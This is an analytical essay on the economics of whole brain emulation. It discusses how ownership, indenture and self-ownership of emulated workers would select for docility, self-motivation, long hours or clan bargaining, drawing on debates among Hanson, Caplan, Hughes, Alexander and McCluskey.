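# Docile or self-motivated: the traits that ownership, indenture and self-ownership would favor in emulated workers

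## Emulated workers and how a labor regime selects among them

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and their connections, and run the resulting model on a computer with a robotic or virtual body attached. The emulation would keep whatever the person knew, liked and resented at the moment of the scan, so nobody would have to program in skills or opinions. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a mind an "em" or, in his early work, an "upload". In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compared making one to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she understands the language it is written in.

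*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. An employer who runs an emulation therefore gets the person's whole character, including the parts that no diary or job interview revealed.

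Human brain emulation is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small organisms such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. For humans, they found a map of about one cubic millimeter of cortex, most of it not yet proofread. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems claims to have run a full fruit fly brain in a simulated body. But Mineault (2026), reviewing several similar demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Every claim about how emulated workers would behave is therefore a prediction, argued from economics, history and psychology.

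People who can port a brain without understanding its larger organization cannot design the worker they want. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, allows them only a limited set of tweaks, so an employer who wants a patient worker has to find a patient person to copy. Hanson also assumes that artificial intelligence is less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, since otherwise few people would pay for emulated labor. That assumption looks less likely to hold now than it did in 2016, but it affects whether a market for emulated workers would exist much more than which workers would succeed in it.

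### Why one template can outweigh a population

Once a brain runs as software, whoever controls the computer can save the brain's state as a template and start as many copies from it as the hardware will hold. The copies begin with identical memories, habits and mood, then diverge as each has its own experiences. All copies descended from one scanned person form a clan. Copies inherit training as well as character, so an employer can pay for one apprenticeship and get any number of skilled workers from it.

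A firm that needs a thousand clerks must ordinarily hire the thousandth-best applicant along with the best, and must pay enough to satisfy the least eager of them. A firm that can copy workers needs to hire only one clerk and can then make a thousand copies of her. Suppose 10,000 people apply and some useful trait follows a bell curve among them. The top thousand will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the single best applicant, and therefore each of her copies, will typically be about 3.85 above it. If the firm searches a million candidates from the same population, the best will typically be nearly 4.9 above the mean.

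Real selection would do somewhat worse, because tests are noisy and a top score is partly luck, but copying helps with this too. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggested putting copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, so that a firm could see how the same candidate, in the same mood, handles a thousand different difficult days.

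Facts about typical people are therefore a poor guide to what emulated workers would be like. If 9,999 in every 10,000 people would refuse to live as an emulation on some very harsh terms, that would still leave 800,000 out of eight billion who would accept, and an occupation needs only one of them who is also good at the job. The result depends on the most extreme template acceptable to whoever has the power to decide, and much of the disagreement about emulated workers is about who would have that power.

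In the limiting case, all workers in an occupation would be copies of one template. Hanson conceded that a large family of copies would lack diversity of thought, a handicap in creative trades. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a world where about a thousand clans earn most of the wages.

### Why wages would fall toward subsistence

Take a contract lawyer, Hanson's example from 1994, who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. She will agree to a copy if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on what it can earn. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she has no reason to stop at one copy, or at ten thousand. Other lawyers may find the resulting wage insulting, but their refusal no longer holds it up, since her copies can do all the work. The argument fits in a line:

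w = max(c, r)

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of the hardware, energy and other services that keep one worker running, and r is the lowest pay that any capable template would accept for a copy of itself. With free copying, the wage depends on the pay the least reluctant template would accept, whereas in an ordinary labor market it depends on the pay the last worker an employer needs would accept.

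Shulman made the same argument in terms of hardware costs. As long as an emulation can earn more than its computer costs to rent, someone can profit by starting another copy. Each new copy lowers wages and raises the price of computing, until the two are equal. Wages that just cover these running costs are subsistence wages. Thomas Malthus expected population growth to push human laborers' wages down to subsistence, but a human worker takes most of two decades to raise, while a copy is ready as soon as there is a machine to run it. Hanson estimates that once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of running costs. He adds that such workers, though poor in this sense, need not feel hunger, pain or exhaustion.

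The argument assumes competition. A clan with no competitors in its trade could limit its own numbers to keep its price up, and Hanson expected some to try. If no capable template found life worth living near running costs, r would stay above c and wages would stop falling at r. Governments could also ration copying, though Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. None of these seems impossible, but each requires somebody to turn down a profit for as long as the arrangement lasts, in a market where a single defector can supply unlimited labor.

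The hardware half of the argument holds whether or not the worker consents. If someone else decides whether to copy her, r drops out and the owner considers only c plus the cost of guarding and motivating her. The same cost pressure then applies to a different set of minds.

### Who holds which power

*The Future of Slavery* (Hanson 2016), a short review of the economics of slavery, treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. A person who has lost all three to someone else is a slave. Emulated workers are software, so they can also be copied and have their minds edited, which gives whoever controls them two powers that no historical slave owner had in this form. A labor regime is a set of rules for who holds each of these five powers.

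| Power | Ownership | Indenture | Self-ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Owner | Depends on the contract | The emulation |
| Work | Owner | Creditor for a term, or the emulation while it repays | The emulation, which sells its labor |
| Modification | Owner | Depends on the contract | The emulation |
| Punishment | Owner | Creditor, within the contract's limits | No private party |
| Income | Owner | Creditor, until the term or debt ends | The emulation |

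Indenture is the loosest of these categories, because it means only that the emulation owes labor or income for a fixed term or until it has paid off a debt. A lender who may also copy and edit the debtor is effectively an owner, while one who may only collect a share of earnings holds a claim closer to a mortgage.

The table shows who may make each decision, but not how they will make it. Hanson describes a "full control" package, in which an owner dictates tasks and enforces them with pain, and a "mixed control" package, in which the owner leaves the details to the slave and lets her keep some earnings or status. Owners tended toward mixed control where the work was complex or sabotage was easy. They could also turn a slave into a debtor, or free her for a ransom paid by her and her associates. An owner who lets a gifted engineer set her own hours still holds every power in the first column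 and can revoke that permission at any time.

Under self-ownership, a copy cannot consent to its terms of life before it exists, but the person it was a moment earlier can. Hanson relies on this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, where an emulation would agree in advance that its copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to live. The copy remembers agreeing, which may or may not bind it as an ordinary promise would. People with different temperaments would presumably disagree about that, which gives the market another trait to select on.

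### Where selection can act

A trait can spread among emulations because people with it are more likely to be scanned, because templates with it get more copies, or because somebody trains or edits it into a template. Ownership, indenture and self-ownership differ in who has a say in each of these steps.

Emulated workers can come only from people who have been scanned. Hanson expects the earliest scans to destroy the brain and the subjects to be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that still forbids slavery, with promising children following soon after. Under self-ownership, each candidate decides whether to be scanned, though whoever pays for the scan chooses among the willing. Under indenture, a lender also chooses among the willing, but more carefully, because repayment depends on the choice. Under ownership, the owner chooses, and the law may or may not require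 the subject's consent. Workers could also be copied from stolen scans. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves, and those copies would have the victim's character.

Emulated workers become numerous by being copied. An owner makes more of whichever template earns the most after the costs of control, and considers its opinion of the plan only so far as that affects output. A self-owned emulation can refuse to be copied. She can also give up that veto, and Hanson imagines some emulations who let anyone copy and run them. Self-ownership therefore selects for willingness to be copied, which an owner may not need. A brilliant worker who dislikes the idea of having copies will leave few of them if she owns herself. Investors still influence which self-owned emulations are copied. Hanson expected them to seek out capable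 people with "extreme and pliable values", because such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. Indenture also gives those investors a contractual hold, so an indebted template must be willing to be copied and the lender must judge the risk acceptable.

Training and editing change the template itself. Shulman described giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, testing the results, making the best performer the template for the next "generation", deleting the rest, and repeating the cycle. Engineers could also alter the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, with an occasional success worth keeping. Ownership makes this easy because the owner can order the trials and deletions. Under self-ownership, every failed copy is a person with a right to object, and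 Shulman thought that self-concerned individuals would rather escape. Under indenture, whether this can be done depends on whether the contract covers editing, and a desperate borrower might sign one that does.

How much workers would differ between regimes probably depends on how well editing works. If Hanson is right that only small tweaks are possible, even owners are limited to roughly the traits found in the scanned pool. He also suspected that ordinary human variety would meet the demand without cruder methods. If editing turns out to be powerful, an owner can change a template until the scanned person would no longer recognize it, and can do so much faster than a self-owned clan, which has to persuade its members first.

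### Traits that look alike at work

An emulation who works twelve hours a day for bare running costs and never complains might be docile. She might also love the work, value being alive so highly that the pay hardly matters to her, have bargained for the best terms on offer, or be devoted to the clan that gets the proceeds. Writers on emulation often treat several of these traits and motives as one. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who expects owners to breed for docility, asks in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* why emulations would not mostly be copies of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. Humility, appetite for work and willingness to serve sometimes occur in the same person, but they also occur separately.

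Docility is readiness to obey, and to accept coercion or modification without resistance. A conscript who hates digging but digs a trench because a sergeant told him to is docile. A mathematician who works through the night on her own problem and ignores the one her department assigned is self-motivated but not docile.

Willingness to accept low pay is a separate trait from obedience. A fisherman who turns down a factory job at twice his income because he would have to answer to a foreman accepts low pay but isn't obedient. An obedient courtier may cost a great deal to employ.

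A worker can love the work and also be ready to bargain. A pianist may be willing to play for nothing and still hold out for a large fee because she knows the hall will pay it. Both traits belong to self-motivation, which means working because one likes the work or its rewards, without being forced. A worker who bargains can also be obedient, like a clerk who haggles hard over his salary every January and does as he is told the rest of the year.

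Loyalty means sharing the aims of a group or principal strongly enough to sacrifice oneself for them. Shulman compares it to the loyalty of a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies were there to carry on her projects. A resistance fighter is loyal in this sense but disobeys every order the occupiers give, while an official who files papers for the old government and then for the occupiers is docile but loyal to nobody. A copy can also accept its own deletion calmly without being devoted to anyone. Hanson argues that peacefully accepting an agreed end takes much less selection than loyal devotion to a clan does, and people often keep hard bargains with parties they don't love.

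On an ordinary working day the five may be impossible to tell apart, and an employer who selects on output alone could end up with any of them. Their differences show when conditions change. If another employer offers more money, the bargainer leaves. If supervision stops, the merely docile worker may slow down, while the one who loves the job carries on. If a thief gives the orders, a docile worker becomes a liability, while a loyal one would not. A human employer can rarely run such trials, and can never repeat them on the same person from the same starting point. The owner of a template could quickly run all of them on identical copies.

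## The self-owned worker who decides whether to copy herself

If emulations own themselves, the mix of emulations working as contract lawyers depends on which lawyers agree to be copied. Hanson simplifies a lawyer's choice by assuming that someone else pays for the copy and that the original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings. The copy therefore has only its own wages to live on, plus the interest on any savings it starts with. When wages are well above the minimum she would accept for a copy, the lawyer may agree even if the copy starts life in debt.

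Hanson then adds her feelings about having copies. She may like their company, but they also compete with her for clients. These feelings raise or lower her minimum, and with it the wage at which copying stops. Many lawyers who want more than that wage have to leave the trade. There are still more contract lawyers than before, and a large fraction are copies of her.

None of this requires her to be docile. She can refuse any offer she dislikes, including one to edit her mind. Hanson's main explanation for why she might ask for so little is that she wants to exist, and he expects the winners to be capable people who "value life even when life is hard".

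### From the lowest wage to the best investment

Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive emulations would now work for subsistence wages. If values stayed as they are, wages might stop falling while still well above running costs. But he expects values to change, because copying passes on a person's values far more reliably than upbringing does, and only people content with the going wage will keep copying themselves. The dominant values would soon be those of the few original emulations willing to work for the least.

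After that, values could change only as fast as people change with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. Hanson thinks even this might be quick, since members of a million-copy family would try hard to differ. He says identical twins, similarly, differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. He cites no study for this, and a wish to stand out among one's copies might affect hobbies more than minimum wages.

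However, he does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible. Copies cost money, so over many rounds of copying he expects selection to favor the values that earn a lineage the highest long-term financial return. People who are reluctant to copy themselves lose out. People who copy themselves wildly because they like the idea become numerous for a while, then fall behind in wealth and numbers. Leisure survives if it raises later productivity enough to make up for the time it takes, and other "frills" disappear.

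Attitudes to death change too. Suppose a copy has a small chance of making a fortune and a large chance of running out of money and losing its hardware. Hanson expects more workers to see that loss as like forgetting a party after drinking too much, because workers who see it that way will make the copy and those who see it as death won't.

The 1994 argument uses two standards of success, asking for the least and earning the most on one's investments. These conflict whenever a clan could profit by charging more than its minimum.

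### Which clan fills the trade

Suppose the hardware, energy and other services for one emulated lawyer cost 100 a month, and contract lawyers currently earn 200. Ada's clan and Bea's clan are equally able. Members of Ada's clan will work for 105, which leaves each of them 5 to spend on herself. Members of Bea's clan want 120, which leaves each of them 20.

Both clans make copies, and the wage falls. Bea's clan stops copying when the wage reaches 120, while Ada's clan continues until it reaches 105. By then no member of Bea's clan thinks the work worth doing, so Ada's clan has the whole trade.

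Now suppose that Bea's clan is 20 percent more productive. Clients care about the price of a contract, and Hanson specifies in a footnote that the wages in his argument are per product rather than per hour. If one unit is the work that one of Ada's copies does in a month, the comparison looks like this:

| Clan | Lowest acceptable pay | Units per month | Lowest price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 105 | 1.0 | 105 |
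| Bea, equally able | 120 | 1.0 | 120 |
| Bea, 20 percent more productive | 120 | 1.2 | 100 |

Bea's clan now does all the work in the trade. Each member earns at least 120, and could earn almost 126 if the clan prices its work just below Ada's 105 per unit.

More generally, the trade goes to the clan with the lowest value of

(c + s) / q

where c is the running cost, s is what the worker wants beyond it, and q is her output. Bea wants four times as much spending money as Ada, yet an advantage in output of just over 14 percent is enough to pay for it, because most of either woman's pay goes on hardware. When wages are close to running costs, a little extra talent outweighs a lot of frugality. When they are further away, frugality counts for more. Hanson's estimate that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of hardware costs leaves room for pay near 400, and a clan that insisted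 on 400 would need to be 3.8 times as productive as Ada's.

### Talent and long hours

Hanson also shifted his emphasis, from mostly how little the winners would accept, in 1994, to mostly how much they would produce, in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). There he compares the typical emulation to a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic gold medalist, and expects it to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and calm, as well as married, religious and an early riser. But in MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he says that the wages of such workers would barely cover the cost of existing. Gifted workers could not charge more for their talent when a thousand copies of them had the same talent.

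Hanson gets this list of traits from what distinguishes productive people today, and in a talk on the book he called the resulting predictions weak. They probably are, because a trait that goes with productivity among millions of ordinary workers may not distinguish the best few hundred from the next few thousand, and an emulation market would be choosing among those people.

The prediction about hours has better support. Hanson expects emulations to be workaholics who work perhaps twelve hours per subjective day, meaning a day as the emulation experiences it. An emulation needs computing power whether she is working or resting. Suppose a lawyer works twelve hours a day and accepts 120 a month. An equally fast lawyer who works eight hours produces two-thirds as much, so clients will pay her 80. That does not cover her hardware, even if she gives up every luxury. Competition therefore selects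 for long hours much more strongly than for cheap tastes, and someone who likes the ninth hour of work has a large advantage over someone who puts up with it.

People can work twelve-hour days. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes in reply to Caplan that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850, or roughly six twelve-hour days. Most of those men presumably needed the money, so the figures are better evidence that people can endure such hours than that they enjoy them.

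An emulation can also have both leisure and low costs. In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays. Each day, when he was ready for work, a system made a thousand copies of him. Each copy did one two-hour job, and only one of the thousand went on to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, but more than 99 percent of the computer time used to run him and his copies went to work. Hanson calls such short-lived copies spurs. He expects them to do most of the work in an emulation economy and to cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they would have learned is lost. A clan that dislikes long hours can therefore compete if its members don't mind ending when the job is done. This makes a taste for work less important and a relaxed attitude to ending more important.

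None of this makes the winning emulations obedient. Hanson expects emulations to resemble people who get and keep power today. Such people flatter their bosses more and criticize them less, but they also ask more directly for what they want. An employer might mistake the flattery for docility.

### Holding up the price

Ada's clan would accept 105 if necessary, but it doesn't always have to. When the clans are equally able, as in the earlier case, no rival will work for less than 120. Ada's clan can then keep its wage at 119 if its members decide jointly when to stop copying. If each member decides for herself, she will find another copy worth making at 119, and together they will bring the wage down to 105.

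Suppose that clients would employ 1,200 lawyers at 105 but only 1,000 at 119. If the clan limits its copies to keep the wage at 119, it has 200 fewer copies but collects 14,000 a month above what its members require, enough to run 140 copies while they train for another trade. The clan does better without this restraint if success means the number of copies in this trade, but better with it if success means wealth that can buy more copies later, which is Hanson's long-run standard. By that standard, a worker who would accept 105 but holds out for 119 does better than one who asks for 105 or one who needs 119.

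Hanson foresaw this in 1994. He compared trained emulations to software, which firms price well above the cost of another copy to recover what they spent on development. He thought families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member was free to make more on her own, though informal arrangements might be enough in some families. In *The Age of Em*, each clan negotiates over labor as a unit, and he expects clan members to trust one another more than families or identical twins do today.

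However, a clan can't keep charging more than the lowest wage a equally able competitor would accept. If a third clan of equal ability would work for 106, Ada's clan cannot charge 119 for long. With about a thousand clans earning most wages across all occupations, some trades might have two or three serious competitors and others dozens. Ada's clan also has to prevent its own members from competing with it. A copy who leaves and starts copying herself freely has the same skills and can undercut everyone. Self-ownership gives her the right to make copies, so the clan needs her to have signed that right away, or to care enough about the others not to use it.

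Employers would also resist depending on a single clan of copies. In *Cooperate or Specialize* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson predicts that emulation societies would be wary of clans that cooperate too strongly, much as modern institutions give up some of the benefits of family ties to gain flexibility. A law firm staffed entirely by copies of Ada would have reason to train a few copies of Bea, even if they cost more.

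Self-ownership seems to favor bargaining, but mostly by clans. A single lawyer has little leverage when a thousand identical copies could replace her tomorrow.

### Unions and minimum wages

The bioethicist James Hughes thought the process would weed out resistance. He had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and the two argued about it on a mailing list in 2006. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) contains the exchange. Hughes asked how the scenario differed from a radical Social Darwinism that would eliminate the "uppety prole uploads", who might want unions or minimum wage laws, and leave only good hard workers content with subsistence.

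Hanson answered that he was forecasting and had not endorsed the result, but he did not deny that selection would work this way. He argued that keeping wages far above the cost of making emulations would require governments to prevent the vast majority of possible emulations from existing, through population controls much harsher than China's at the time. To stop the selection of values as well, governments would have to severely limit how many copies any one person could make.

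Hughes was willing to control copying because, in his view, people who do not yet exist have no rights, so restricting copies wrongs nobody. Hanson leaned the other way and thought that lives worth living should count even before anyone creates them. Hughes also pointed out that a society can change which traits selection rewards. It could ban work beyond 50 hours a week, whatever stimulants people take, outlaw drugs or chips that induce loyalty, and require every emulation to spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on its own enrichment.

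The 30 percent rule shows both the appeal and the difficulty of such laws. A worker who spends 30 percent of her computing time on herself costs about 43 percent more per unit of output than an otherwise identical worker who spends none, so in an unregulated market she would soon lose her job. If the rule binds everyone, it puts no clan at a disadvantage, and people who want a life outside work can compete. But anyone who evades it gets about 43 percent more output for the same cost.

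Hanson's more extreme example of evasion involves John Smith, an emulation who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware costs $1 a year per emulation, and the legal minimum wage is $100. If he obeys the law, he pays $1,000,000 a year. If he staffs the business with copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus whatever it costs to hide the computers. Ordinary labor law relies heavily on workers reporting their employers, but these workers have no reason to, since each remembers thinking up the plan. Inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product required. Hanson doubted that regulators could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

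Hughes replied that employers already evade minimum wage laws, and that the remedy is better enforcement, which automated monitoring should make cheaper. The two agreed that enforcement would need global governance, because any "free wage zone" would attract the work.

Hughes seems right that, without such enforcement, selection would remove people who hold out for higher wages on principle while other clans undercut them. He gave less attention to the clan itself, which is close to an ideal union. Its members have the same skills and much the same interests, and they can agree on a wage and a limit on their numbers before most of them exist. Selection would eliminate the workers who extend this solidarity to other clans.

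### Whether anything but work survives

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted most of Hanson's forecast but worried that it stopped too early. In his 2016 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, he imagined a spectrum from the present to an economy in which machines trade with machines and no human purpose remains. Along it he placed emulations with leisure time, then emulations without it, then emulations whose minds engineers have adjusted for work.

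Hanson suggests that many of the most productive emulations might accept changes that suppress sexual desire. Alexander replied that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expected the change to come almost as soon as emulations existed. He expected stimulants to follow. An emulation has no heart or liver for a drug to harm, engineers could apply the effect to selected brain regions, and a saved copy could replace any mind that went wrong. Engineers could also run controlled trials on thousands of identical subjects. He also imagined bosses controlling their workers' reward centers. Combined with the stimulants, this would produce workers who think only about the task in front of them and don't want to think about anything else.

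In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that such workers would not be very productive. Breaks raise output even among highly motivated people. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and follow office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. Human mental habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expected employers to repair and reuse them rather than discard them. His example was Alexander himself, who held a demanding full-time job, wrote long essays in his spare time, and would probably not get more done on drugs that made him forget sex. Hanson limited his claim to the early part of the era and offered no assurances about the long term.

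He had looked for evidence of what heavy work displaces in Overcoming Bias' *Seeking What Work Cuts Stories*, where he asked readers who worked about eighty hours a week what they had given up, and compared weekdays with weekends in a 2010 survey of how Americans spend their time. People slept, ate and groomed themselves for nearly as long on weekdays as on weekends, but spent much less time on religion, art and social events. They socialized for 0.55 hours a day on weekdays and 1.07 on weekends. The evidence is crude, since churches hold their main services on weekends and friends are free then, but it suggests that long hours reduce the activities Alexander feared losing well before they reduce sleep.

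Hanson later told Caplan, also on Overcoming Bias, that "extreme submission and workaholic scenarios seem implausible", and pointed to his answer to Alexander for the reasons. Those reasons mainly count against workaholism. They explain why a good lawyer needs rest, curiosity and friends, but a lawyer with all three might still do whatever her employer tells her. The better argument against extreme submission is that a self-owned worker gains nothing from it that she couldn't get by agreeing to the terms of each job.

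Self-ownership prevents a boss from controlling an emulation's reward switch, because only the emulation can authorize a change to her mind, but it gives her less protection against competition. Suppose that Ada's clan, which works for 105, accepts a stimulant that raises output by more than 5 percent. It can now sell a unit of work for less than 100. An equally able clan is free to refuse the stimulant, but it will be replaced by one that accepts, because it cannot cover its hardware costs at that price even if its members take nothing for themselves.

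Whether Alexander's workers appear under self-ownership therefore depends on whether such changes raise output. Hanson's reasons for doubt are strongest for someone with a long career, who has colleagues to win over and time to find hidden problems. They are weaker for spurs, because a copy that exists for one hour has no office politics and can start rested if the original takes a break before copying. A stimulant that helps for an hour but does damage over a year would suit such a copy, and the original could stay off the drug.

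## The owned worker chosen for docility

Caplan, who argued with Hanson over *The Age of Em* in blog posts in 2016, did not expect many emulations to get the chance to refuse anything. Hanson summarized him as claiming that all emulations would be full slaves with no human personality. Caplan replied that this overstated his view, and that he expected a large majority to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". A few free emulations, or a few slaves with distinct personalities, would not refute the corrected claim. Most emulations could also turn out to be effectively slaves but keep their human personalities, which would make only part of his claim true.

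He gave five premises:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either.
2. At first, humans would control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide those choices, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. Those barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know exactly what each worker can do. The reason is weaker still if owners can choose docile people to begin with.
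4. Copying would remove that ignorance. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and threaten all later copies with horrible pain if they did worse.
5. Human control would last. Kindness would cost more as the emulation economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organize a rebellion.

Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe and nobody suffering. The economic argument depends on emulations behaving as frightened people would, not on whether they are conscious.

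### Sympathy for software

Caplan thinks that human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate, and that people feel only a little of it for other animals. In a later post, he predicted that people would treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like video game characters. As evidence he cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change the moment people learn that someone who looks human is a machine. One of his readers, Kenny, replied that television episodes are extremely weak evidence, and asked whether people would really be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives, cry, and contact their representatives in government.

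The first emulations would also remember being successful surgeons or engineers, and their spouses and lawyers might take their calls. But Caplan thinks domestic slaves were treated better than field slaves because people have more sympathy for those they see every day, and most customers would never meet an emulation who drafts contracts inside a data center.

### Why one template is enough

Hanson replied to the second premise in *Caplan Debate Status*. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, he concluded that either the first people scanned see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody kills them against their will.

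This is a good reason to think the earliest emulations would wake up among people who meant them well. It is a weaker reason to think they would stay with such people, because companies can be sold, and if the volunteer is legally dead and the emulation is company property, nobody can easily enforce what the company promised her.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson also conceded that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive emulation, copies of it could fill a whole slave sector. This concession matters more than the objection. A planter who wanted a thousand field hands had to get a thousand captives or wait for children to grow up, but an owner of emulations needs only one stolen scan, one bankrupt volunteer, or one person who agreed to everything. Treating every other volunteer well doesn't make that sector any smaller, just as most contract lawyers' reluctance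 to work for less doesn't keep the wage up.

Hanson thought the number of enslaved emulated workers would depend on demand. He expected full control to work best for some jobs but considered most jobs too complex for it. For those jobs he favored looser arrangements such as debt, and he doubted that slavery would improve the work much, since it hurts motivation.

He also noted that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and put slaves at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and in the American South. The figure for the South is too low. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the share ran from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. Past shares are a poor guide to emulations anyway, because they depended on the supply of captives, and the owner of a template can make copies without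 that limit.

### Threats on complicated jobs

Hanson's main objection is that threats would not get good work out of emulations. He argued on Overcoming Bias that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labor, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly rely on other motives. He thinks the best guide to emulations is the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and he doubts that torture would make those people more productive in the long run.

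Caplan (2016) replied that threats of pain can make workers productive if they are not free to quit. He said the research Hanson relies on concerns workers who can quit, and who would leave if a boss threatened them with pain. His counterexample is the Soviet nuclear program, whose top scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly gave Stalin a bomb. He agreed that Soviet and Nazi slave labor was usually unproductive, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

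His point about the research is fair, but his example is less persuasive. The scientists also had stolen American designs to work from, and generous rewards and a recent German invasion to motivate them, so it is hard to know how much the fear added. American scientists, who could resign, had tested a bomb four years earlier.

Caplan's better argument relies on copying. Historical owners often offered slaves cash or better treatment as well as punishing them, and he thinks this was because they couldn't tell what each slave was capable of. Such an owner will set some quotas too high, then have to punish people who did their best. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90 percent of his slaves. The owner of a template can use trial copies to learn what she is capable of and set the quota just below that, so he rarely has to carry out a threat.

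However, a trial copy would know that its score sets the quota for every later copy. If it cares more about those copies than about itself, it will hold back even under threat of deletion. Trials therefore work best on people who feel little of the solidarity with their own copies that clans depend on to do well under self-ownership.

Quotas also work only for output that can be counted. An owner can count finished contracts, but he can't easily tell whether a lawyer overlooked a problem that nobody knew was there. Copying would help here too, because he could give the same contract to ten copies and punish those who missed what the others found. Doing this with one contract in a hundred would add about 9 percent to his hardware bill, which is a lot in a trade where everyone earns little more than their running costs.

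Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's five premises, doubted that owners would have such good information. He thought it plausible only for tasks that stay fairly uniform over long periods of an emulation's own time. Emulations could run much faster than humans, and at a thousand times human speed, one day for the owner is nearly three years for the worker. McCluskey estimated that a human who checked on ordinary workers once a day would see them once every three or four of their years, about as often as shipowners a few centuries ago saw sailors on the longest voyages. Slavery did not usually work well under such conditions. Top managers, who might run faster still, would do something like millennia of work between checks.

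Emulated overseers could run as fast as the workers, but somebody would have to watch the overseers too. McCluskey expected emulated managers to empathize with their staff for the same reasons that human managers do. He thought a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion, or with a start-up owned by emulations. He thought such owners might become wealthy before humans could react.

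Caplan compared human owners to chief executives, who don't have time to follow the details but are ultimately in control. But a chief executive hears from her managers every week of their working lives, while the owner McCluskey describes might hear from managers once in a thousand years.

His objection is strongest for emulations with long careers and hardly applies to the short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs. An owner can inspect one template at leisure, start every copy from it, and end each copy an hour later, before its attitude toward him has time to change. Owners would thus find it easiest to control workers who never build up experience, but would have to trust those with long careers.

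### When docility pays

Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them into compliance. Historically, owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and he thinks emulation would achieve the same result faster.

In an invented example, hardware for one worker costs 100 a month. An independent worker produces output worth 130 and costs 20 to coerce, while a docile one produces output worth 115 and costs 2 to coerce.

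| Template | Output | Hardware | Coercion | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 130 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Docile | 115 | 100 | 2 | 13 |
| Independent, with valuable initiative | 140 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Docility wins by 13 to 10. If the job rewards initiative, and this raises the independent worker's output to 140, docility loses by 13 to 20. The hardware cancels out because both workers need it, so the docile template is the better buy whenever

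y₁ − y₂ < k₁ − k₂

where y is output, k is the cost of coercion, 1 stands for the independent worker and 2 for the docile one. Here the saving on coercion is 18. The docile worker may produce up to 18 less and still be worth choosing.

Because an owner can fill a trade with copies of either template, a small change in these numbers can change the character of every worker in it. The owner copies only the docile worker if the independent one produces 132, but only the independent one if she produces 134. Caplan could therefore be right about some trades and Hanson about others.

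The comparison also exposes a tension in Caplan's argument. Suppose that trial copies give the owner such good information that coercing the independent worker costs 10 rather than 20. The owner's profit from that worker rises to 20, making the independent worker a better choice than the docile one even though the job has not changed. Effective threats and docility are substitutes, so the more Caplan relies on his fourth premise, the less reason an owner has to breed for docility.

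In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson made the related objection that docility can be a huge priority only if emulations rebel often and at great cost. In that case slaves are expensive to keep, and owners who avoid the expense by choosing extremely docile people give up initiative and creative thought. He argued that slaves are at a big disadvantage to free workers either way.

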